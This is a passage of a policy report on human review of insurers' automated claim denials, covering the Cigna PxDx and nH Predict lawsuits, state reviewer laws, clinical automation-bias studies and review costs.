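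PxDx also removed a cost that had protected patients. Former executives said an ordinary denial, with a nurse screening the claim and a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna paid many cheap claims. Once a doctor could deny a claim in about a second, denying it became cheaper than paying it. In 2014 Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, after its staff estimated that doing so would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. A rule that only a clinician may deny care discourages denials of cheap claims only if the clinician has to spend time on each one.

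Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor seems to have looked at the records and still reached a poor decision, so requiring doctors to open the file would not have been enough here.

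### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect". It also pointed out that the reviews come after the care, so a denial costs the patient money but doesn't prevent treatment. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx denials. He defended the system, saying that the list caught claims for care Cigna thought unneeded or even harmful, and that having doctors check each one by hand would add administrative expense.

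In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admitted using the process to determine whether certain high-volume, low-cost services were medically necessary. A spokesperson told KFF Health News that the claims-denial process "is not powered by AI". That seems right from ProPublica's description, in which PxDx looks like a list written by a person and a program that checks claims against it. A statute that regulates only machine learning would not cover PxDx, the best-known case of mass sign-off.

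The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing from the same lawsuit, is the most useful statement of each side's case. In it, Cigna's lawyers say the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate but don't offer another. They say medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial. They do not mention the patient's medical record. So even on Cigna's account, the doctor was mostly confirming a mismatch between two codes that the program had already found. Cigna argues that its doctors could work quickly because the coverage policies already reflect the scientific literature. That is a fair point when the diagnosis code is right and the policy anticipated the patient's situation, but a doctor who sees only the codes can't tell whether either condition holds.

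The plaintiffs are members of plans that Cigna administered. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's policies promised a medical director's decision on medical necessity, while the directors took no real part. In March 2025 the federal court in Sacramento dismissed their main claim, for the benefits themselves, but let some of them pursue two others. The first is that Cigna breached its duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, to follow the plan documents and act solely in members' interests. The second relies on California's unfair competition law and a state statute that the plaintiffs say requires licensed physicians to make these decisions. The Physicians Make Decisions Act later amended that same statute, so California already had a rule about who could deny care, though it specified much less about what that person had to do.

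A ruling on a motion to dismiss settles only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. Since then the two sides have been gathering evidence. According to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and is coordinating testimony with a similar suit in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30, 2026, to approve a class of 3 million members. The parties' proposed schedule would give Cigna until January 11, 2027, to oppose the request. The court has not yet ruled on whether signing a PxDx batch counts as a review.

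### nH Predict and the pressure to agree

In the lawsuits over a tool called nH Predict, the plaintiffs complain less about the speed of reviews than about whether staff could disagree with the software.

nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, for example in a nursing facility after a broken hip. It compares the patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients. The database covers about six million people, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, built the tool and also served Humana. Both insurers face proposed class actions from members of their Medicare Advantage plans.

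The lead plaintiff against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. The estate alleges that the algorithm caused the cutoff, and UnitedHealth disputes this.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day forecast, 1 percent is less than five hours. An employee who gave one patient an extra day would miss the target if it applied to each patient, and would have to shorten someone else's stay to meet it if it applied to the caseload average. The Humana plaintiffs allege that employees cannot deviate from the tool's forecast,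 and that Humana disciplines and fires those who do. No court has found that either insurer did this.

The widely repeated "90 percent error rate" for nH Predict is based only on denials that patients appealed. According to the UnitedHealth complaint, about 90 percent of appeals succeeded, but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. It could also still be high, because many of these patients are old and ill and may not have had the energy to contest a denial.

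UnitedHealth responds that the plaintiffs start from a "faulty premise" because nH Predict does not make coverage determinations. It asked the court to decide first whether it had used the tool "in place of physician medical directors" in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, leaves how UnitedHealth used the tool to be decided at a later stage.

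Even if UnitedHealth never used the tool in place of a physician, the plaintiffs could still have a point. A physician might have signed every denial but known that a run of stays longer than the forecast would mean trouble at work, and the forecast would then have decided most of the cases. The March order allows for this possibility by requiring UnitedHealth to produce documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care. UnitedHealth must also show whether its developers designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions and what its internal AI Review Board concluded about it. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data.

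The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth took on naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the software, so the rate alone can't show which of them caused the increase.

### What the courts have allowed so far

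Both cases have survived because of promises in the insurers' plan documents. UnitedHealth's documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim threw out several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but kept the claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. He later limited those claims to breaches of the plan documents' terms.

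In the Humana case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky reasoned that most of the plaintiffs' claims concern the process, not the result (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025). Members say they paid premiums for an individual assessment and got a software forecast. They could win on that basis without proving that any particular denial was wrong. Claims for fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith are going ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025).

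The court had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage. They allege that Humana denied the same care to a patient named Sharon Merkley seven times in 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. If that is true, no rule about the quality of a single review would have helped much, because Humana could have issued another denial.

The latest rulings are procedural. On September 1, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts. The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth raised its filed-rate defense more than a year late. That defense generally blocks suits that would change a price on file with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order*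 (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 15, 2026, to move for class certification, with written arguments running to April 2027.

An insurer that loses these cases could protect itself by rewriting its plan documents to promise less. It couldn't avoid a statute's definition of a review that way, at least for the plans the statute covers.

### What a statute can require of the reviewer

Legislators have chosen quite different duties. The table lists some of the enacted laws and four proposed bills, with the bills described from Mondaq's account.

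| Measure | Status | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania HB 1925 and SB 1113 | Bills | Read the clinical records, document the assessment, and judge independently of the AI when denying |
| Louisiana SB 246 | Bill | A physician reviews all medical records and signs the denial |
| Oklahoma HB 3675 | Bill | A qualified professional reviews each determination |
| Utah SB 319 | Law from January 1, 2027 | Use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on another source's recommendation |
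| Arizona HB 2175 | Law | The medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgment |
| Alabama SB 63 | Law | Weigh the AI's recommendation against the patient's circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation |
| California SB 1120 and Washington SB 5395 | Laws | Consider the requesting provider's recommendation, the clinical history and the patient's circumstances |
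| Georgia SB 444 | Law from January 1, 2027 | A clinical peer "participates" |

Oklahoma's bill is the weakest of the proposals. Mondaq points out that it neither requires independent judgment nor stops the reviewer from relying on the AI's output. A reviewer could accept every AI recommendation and still comply. The Pennsylvania bills are the strictest, and would also require insurers to file a yearly statement on their use of AI.

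**Opening the record.** This duty would have changed PxDx more than any other duty, because its doctors worked without the patient's file. An insurer's computers can log that someone opened a file, but not that anyone read it. An insurer could also evade the duty less obviously by showing the reviewer a summary written by software. In the back-scan case, the program missed the last page of the notes, which recorded weakness in the patient's foot. A summary by the same program would omit the weakness too, and the reviewer could honestly report having gone through everything on the screen. A rule should therefore specify the notes as the clinic sent them. Louisiana's requirement to review "all" records may go too far, because a long hospital stay can produce hundreds of pages, and reviewers who can't read them all will get used to certifying that they did.

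If a law requires the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's account, an insurer can comply with one line in a template that thanks the doctor and says the reviewer considered the recommendation. Compliance is harder to fake if the reviewer must write down the doctor's reason for the request and respond to it, because the doctor will notice if the reviewer gets the reason wrong.

**Reaching a separate view.** Utah, Arizona and the sponsors in Pennsylvania want independent judgment, but a reviewer can exercise it, or claim to, after seeing the software's answer. A stricter rule would make the reviewer record a view before the software's recommendation appears. Even then, a busy reviewer could enter "deny" every time and adjust afterward. The reviewer could also infer the software's answer if the queue holds only requests that the software would not approve. An insurer could make this harder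 by mixing in past requests that the software had approved, though reviewers would then spend time on closed cases.

Pennsylvania's bills would require the reviewer to document the assessment. New Hampshire's HB 1406 would require a written notice with the basis for the denial and a record of whether AI assisted. Cigna's lawyers say that the PxDx letters already gave the specific reason, the coverage policy and instructions for an appeal, although van Terheyden found his letter vague. A program can easily attach a reason to a denial, and generative tools can write a fluent paragraph that includes the patient's details. Written reasons are therefore poor evidence that the reviewer did the thinking, but they are still worth requiring because the treating doctor can check them for mistakes.

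**Freedom to disagree.** Nebraska bans rewarding or penalizing reviewers by their number of denials. This only partly protects their freedom to disagree with the software, because an insurer could instead hold them to a forecast of days of care, as naviHealth allegedly did, without counting denials. A better rule would ban any target, bonus or discipline that depends on how often or how far a reviewer departs from the software. Insurers would object, with some reason, that they need to correct reviewers who are often wrong. They could do that by looking at appeals, or by having a second clinician read a sample of cases, without treating the software's answer as the right one. A manager could still quietly promote reviewers who agree with the software.

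A minimum review time and a daily cap on denials are the most direct responses to Jones's microsecond. With a two-minute minimum, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 10,000 hours instead of 100. But any minimum will be too long for a duplicate claim and too short for a complicated hospital stay, and a reviewer can meet it by leaving ten files open at once. A daily cap is harder to get around because it doesn't depend on what happened on the screen. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would reach any sensible cap almost immediately. The insurer would most likely respond by spreading the signatures over more people, including doctors whose main job is something else.

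The way insurers measure reviewers' work also influences its pace. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard that showed how many PxDx cases they had cleared, according to ProPublica. A regulator who wants to know how long reviewers spend on cases could start by requesting such documents.

### A sample file for one denial

Oklahoma's bill would let the insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's use of AI at any time, so insurers would have to keep some kind of record. Mondaq notes that the bill sets no explicit documentation requirements, so an inspector might find only a name and a time stamp.

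The file below is invented. The patient has back pain but is not the earlier patient with the weak foot, whose scan a careful reviewer would have approved. The insurer covers a scan after six weeks of physical therapy without improvement, or immediately if there is any sign of nerve damage.

| Entry | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Request | MRI of the lower back, not urgent. Received March 2, 2026, from the patient's family doctor with 11 pages of notes |
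| Reviewer | Physician, board certified in physical medicine and rehabilitation, with license number and direct telephone number |
| Records read | All 11 pages as the clinic sent them, March 4, 10:02 to 10:13 a.m. |
| Treating doctor's reason | The patient is a roofer, still in pain after therapy, and wants to know whether returning to work is safe |
| Reviewer's first view | Saved at 10:15, before the software's result appeared. Deny for now. Strength, reflexes and feeling normal in both legs on February 26 (page 7). Pain easing since therapy began on January 28 (pages 8 to 10) |
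| Software's result | Shown at 10:16. Deny, because the notes record only four weeks of therapy |
| Disagreement with the software | The count is wrong. The patient had an earlier week at another clinic (page 10), which makes five. The decision stays the same |
| Call to the treating doctor | 10:20, six minutes. The doctor confirmed that there was no new weakness or numbness, and still thinks a scan would help the patient decide about work |
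| Answer to the doctor | A scan can't show whether roofing is safe for this patient. An examination of strength and movement would say more, and the plan covers it |
| Reason sent to the patient | "Your examination showed no sign of nerve damage, and your pain is improving with therapy. You have had five of the six weeks that we ask for before a scan." |
| What would change the decision | Any new weakness, numbness or bladder trouble, at once. Otherwise, no further improvement by March 11 |
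| Decision | Denied March 4, 10:34 a.m. Signed by the reviewer, with instructions for an appeal |

Software could produce most of these entries, including a plausible first view and a small disagreement with its own output. The telephone call with the treating doctor is the hardest to invent, because the doctor can say whether it took place.

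## Whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

A reviewer can read all the notes, call the treating doctor and still approve a wrong recommendation. Rules on human review rest on the assumption that reviewers will catch enough of the software's errors to justify the time review takes. Researchers have tested that assumption mainly on clinicians who diagnose patients from written cases. No comparable experiment on insurance reviewers seems to have been published.

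### A model built to mislead

Between April 2022 and January 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had systematically biased.

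The clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time on their own. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62 percent.

About half of the clinicians also saw an image that explained what the model had relied on. When the model was biased, the image should have revealed it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that looked at low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians who saw explanations from a biased model still scored 9.1 points below the baseline, 2.3 points better than without explanations. That difference is too small to rule out chance, though the data are compatible with a benefit of up to 7 points.

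Explanations added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the surgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw a model's prediction and to 88.5 percent when they also saw an explanation. The additional gain from the explanation was not statistically significant.

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) reports that AB 1979's author cites the fall from 73 to 62 percent as a sign that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The 2026 bill concerns AI in patient care. That reading is fair, but 62 percent is a poor estimate of how clinicians perform in practice, because the researchers built the model to mislead them.

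### Language models that are sometimes wrong

Newer experiments use language models, programs such as ChatGPT that answer in prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using and questioning such tools. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

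Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in gave the first group an average of 84.9 percent across all six cases and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the three with faulty advice. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70 percent of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

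A physician who makes the same mistake as a machine may not have deferred to it, because some cases mislead both people and software. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured that overlap. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its suggestion was wrong, physicians made the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 percent of the time if they couldn't. The study was small, so the gap could be due to chance. An auditor who counted every shared mistake as automation bias would have attributed to the assistant many errors that physicians make without it. Overall, the assistant helped physicians name the right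 diagnosis among their top three, which they did in 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent without it.

The most detailed counts come from dermatology. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone first. Then they saw the answer of a language model that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them, and they could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Combining the published counts shows what they did with the system's right and wrong answers:

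| | Physician finally right | Physician finally wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| System wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

The physicians caught 31 of the system's 92 mistakes, about a third. In 44 of the other 61 cases, their own first answer had also been wrong. In the remaining 17, they changed a right answer to a wrong one. They also gave a wrong final answer 67 times when the system was right, mostly because they kept their first answer.

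Physicians who had the right answer kept it in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported the system's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so a physician who was already wavering may have been readier to see support. Still, the pattern should worry anyone who designs a denial screen. A recommendation that quotes the coverage policy will nearly always look well supported, because the policy does require six weeks of therapy, but the mistake is more likely to be in the facts about the patient.

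Kidney specialists did much better at resisting bad advice. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 participants, most of them nephrologists in France. One group worked alone, and the other gave its own diagnoses before seeing a fixed suggestion from GPT-5. Only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after the physician saw a wrong suggestion. The 69 may include cases where the model agreed with the physician, which would make the result less impressive. The same physicians often did not take good advice, correcting only 85 of the 178 wrong first answers for which the model had the right one.

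The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The model was more accurate than most of them, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers attributed this to the radiologists giving the model's output too little weight.

### Clinicians with AI against AI alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on the same cases. In a later trial on managing patients' care, summarized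 in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outscore GPT-4 alone.

The physicians may not have known how to use the tool. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using the same cases and 70 US physicians. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case itself, list where its conclusions differed from the physician's and criticize both sets of conclusions. This version raised the physicians' scores by 7 to 10 points, but they still did not outperform the model.

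| Experiment | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (mean score) | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the order | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (right diagnosis in top three) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues (right answers) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5%, from the published counts |

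In Everett's trial, the difference between physicians with AI and AI alone was not statistically significant. The design of all four experiments also suits the software. Someone has already gathered the relevant facts and written them up, which is a large part of the work in a clinic, and language models have learned from a great deal of text in that form.

The pattern extends well beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured each as a standardized difference, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

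That average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One team in the pool used the same design on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. At classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the software. In more than 95 percent of the systems in their pool, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly what most of the state laws require for denials.

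The same team has since replaced this analysis with one that AI agents keep up to date by finding new papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results as of October 26, 2026, from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, nearly all of them new and all on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone. The uncertainty ranges for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so the results don't show that the problem has grown, but better models have not removed it.

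The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output, and also when they and the AI handled different parts of a task. Neither factor had made a significant difference in 2024. These results are correlations across very different experiments, and people checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The update also excludes fixed-rule programs and simple predictive models, so it offers little evidence about a system like Cigna's PxDx.

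Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful reading of the 2024 data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers had told participants the right answer after a case. When people got both explanations and this feedback, the combination of person and AI tended to beat either alone, by about 0.3. When they got explanations without feedback, it fell short by about the same amount. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, and the uncertainty range for the feedback group's estimate includes zero. But it makes sense that people can't learn when to distrust a tool if nobody tells them when it was wrong.

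### What raises or lowers the catch rate

In the sample denial file, the reviewer had to save a first view before seeing the software's result. Experiments on the order of viewing support that precaution less than one might expect. In Everett's trial, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85 percent and those who formed their own view first averaged 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies that also found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work to the other.

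However, Everett's team planted no errors, and its model did better than the physicians, so physicians who let it sway them usually improved. Recording a first view is meant to protect the cases in which the software is wrong, and the evidence on those is thin and inconsistent. The kidney specialists and the dermatology physicians both recorded their own answers first, but the kidney specialists almost never gave up a right answer, while the dermatology physicians gave up 17 of 48.

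Everett and colleagues also found that the physician's answer can influence the software. When the physician went first and the software saw the answer, the software's own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of cases, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's input. When the software went first, the figure was 3 percent. An insurer that records a reviewer's first view should therefore keep it from the software, or agreement between the two will mean very little.

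Time may matter more than order. The physicians in Pakistan had twelve and a half minutes for each case, and those in Everett's trial took between ten and twelve. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds on a PxDx denial, according to its internal records, and a reviewer can't verify anything in that time without the medical record. None of the trials here randomly assigned clinicians to heavier or lighter caseloads, so they don't show how fast the catch rate falls as the queue grows. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify.

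The trials also contain far more errors than a working system should. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

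Rarer errors are probably harder to catch, though these trials did not compare different error rates. The nearest evidence comes from experiments outside medicine, in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. Making mismatches rarer biased their answers, according to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. Suppose an insurer's software is wrong in one of every fifty denials it recommends. A reviewer who agreed with every denial would be right 98 percent of the time and would look accurate. A thousand denials would include only twenty errors that could distinguish this reviewer from a careful one, which is why some auditors would plant test cases.

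Software can also mislead reviewers by leaving something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Its closest parallel in insurance is the back-scan case, where nothing on the screen would have prompted the reviewer to look for the patient's weak foot.

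Reviewers can't detect some failures from a single case. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no way to know these error rates.

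Displaying the software's confidence has had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that it had no significant effect. In the face-matching experiments, telling people how accurate the AI was did not help. Showing them the AI's similarity score for the two faces made them rely on it more but did not make them better at rejecting its mistakes.

A warning about the particular case seems to work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All of the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with serious errors planted in three of its answers. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic-light color for each answer. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different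 families. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The result is encouraging, but the other models helped catch the errors, and a mistake that all of them share would presumably get a green light.

Training helps clinicians use these tools, but there is less evidence that it helps them resist the tools' errors. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, trained physicians in a lower-income setting scored 71.4 percent with a language model and 42.6 percent without one. The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not protect its graduates from the planted errors, but everyone in that trial had taken the course, so it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

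There is firmer evidence that experience helps reviewers catch mistakes. Wrong suggestions hurt the very experienced mammogram readers least, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the wider literature, found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. These findings give some support to laws that require a clinical peer, provided that "peer" means someone who knows the condition. But even the most experienced mammogram readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

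### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on software for long enough might become worse at working without it. Sánchez's search, last updated in August 2026, found only one study with direct evidence of this.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published data from four endoscopy centers in Poland that had begun to use AI during colonoscopies. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the live video. The study covered only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before the centers adopted it and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists who performed them found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before adoption and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. The drop remained after adjustment for other factors.

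Nobody assigned the endoscopists to use AI or not, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Patients who got a colonoscopy without AI after the change may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed, and adenoma detection might vary with the season. Three months is also too short to tell whether the loss lasts. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, which seems right.

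The evidence that the software helps while it is running is stronger. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, endoscopists found adenomas in 54.8 percent of patients when they used AI and 40.4 percent when they did not. Breast screening with AI also found more cancers in a large Swedish trial. A clinic that always has the software available might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in exchange.

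An insurer's reviewer is in a different position, because the law relies on the reviewer to notice when the software is wrong. Physicians who spend years confirming recommendations and seldom read a file from the beginning could gradually lose the unaided judgment this job depends on, but no one has measured whether they do.

### What carries over to insurance

Stanford researchers expect the same biases in insurers' offices. They worry that reviewers may anchor on an AI-written summary they read first, trust the tool too much, or feel pressure from their employer to side with it, according to the Becker's article *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. They most want to know how long reviewers spend on the files they deny, but insurers have not shared that. Many insurers also don't document how accurate their models are, according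 to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, so outsiders can't work out how many errors reviewers have to catch.

The findings on deference probably apply to insurance reviewers, who are also clinicians and read recommendations under more time pressure than the participants in these trials. They would also apply to recommendations from colleagues, so a physician who signs whatever a nurse recommends is no safer a check than one who signs whatever the software recommends. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

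Checking a denial may be easier than checking a diagnosis. Whether the notes record six weeks of therapy is a narrow question, which a reviewer can answer in a minute if the software points to the relevant page. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI has helped most in breast screening and colonoscopy because the clinician can easily inspect the spot it marks. Easy inspection would not help with a fact that the software missed altogether.

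Insurance reviewers' biggest disadvantage is probably a lack of feedback. The course of an illness often shows whether a diagnosis was right, but a reviewer may learn that a denial was wrong only if the patient appeals, and few do. Human reviewers were already making many mistakes before AI arrived. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* cites research in which 82 percent of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded. That figure covers only contested denials, but those denials would still make good training material if insurers showed them to the reviewers who signed them.

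The dermatology table's comparison with AI alone gives the 67 cases in which physicians went wrong against a correct system the same weight as the others. But where software may approve care by itself, a reviewer who overrules it can only turn a recommended denial into an approval, so a needless override harms patients less than a missed error does. If reviewers caught a third of the wrong denials, as the dermatology physicians caught a third of the wrong answers, a third of the wrongly denied patients would get their care without an appeal, even though the combination might still score below the software on overall accuracy. Insurers could cancel out part of that benefit by setting the software to recommend more denials, expecting a person to check them.

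## Working out what review costs

An insurer has to pay a reviewer for every file, including the many in which the software made no mistake. The yearly bill is the product of four numbers:

*annual cost = requests × share reviewed × hours per review × reviewer's hourly cost*

This example uses hypothetical numbers. An insurer receives 1,000,000 requests a year, and its software marks 8 percent of them for denial. A physician spends ten minutes on each of those 80,000 cases, at $150 an hour in pay, benefits and overhead. The reviews take about 13,300 hours and cost $2.0 million, or $25 each. If each physician works 1,800 hours a year, the insurer needs about seven.

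Some bills, such as Pennsylvania's, would require a person to review approvals too. That would mean a million reviews a year, which would cost $25 million and occupy about 93 physicians. If physicians instead signed only the denials, at Cigna's reported pace of 1.2 seconds each, they would finish a year's worth in 27 hours, for about $4,000.

These are gross costs. A new law adds only what the insurer was not already spending. California had reserved medical denials for licensed professionals before it passed SB 1120, and insurers told legislators they never relied on software alone. If that was true, the act added little to their reviewing time. An insurer that had been signing denials in batches would face nearly the whole $2 million.

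### Better numbers for the inputs

Insurers don't publish how long their reviewers take, so most of these inputs have to stay assumptions, though a few can be checked against real figures.

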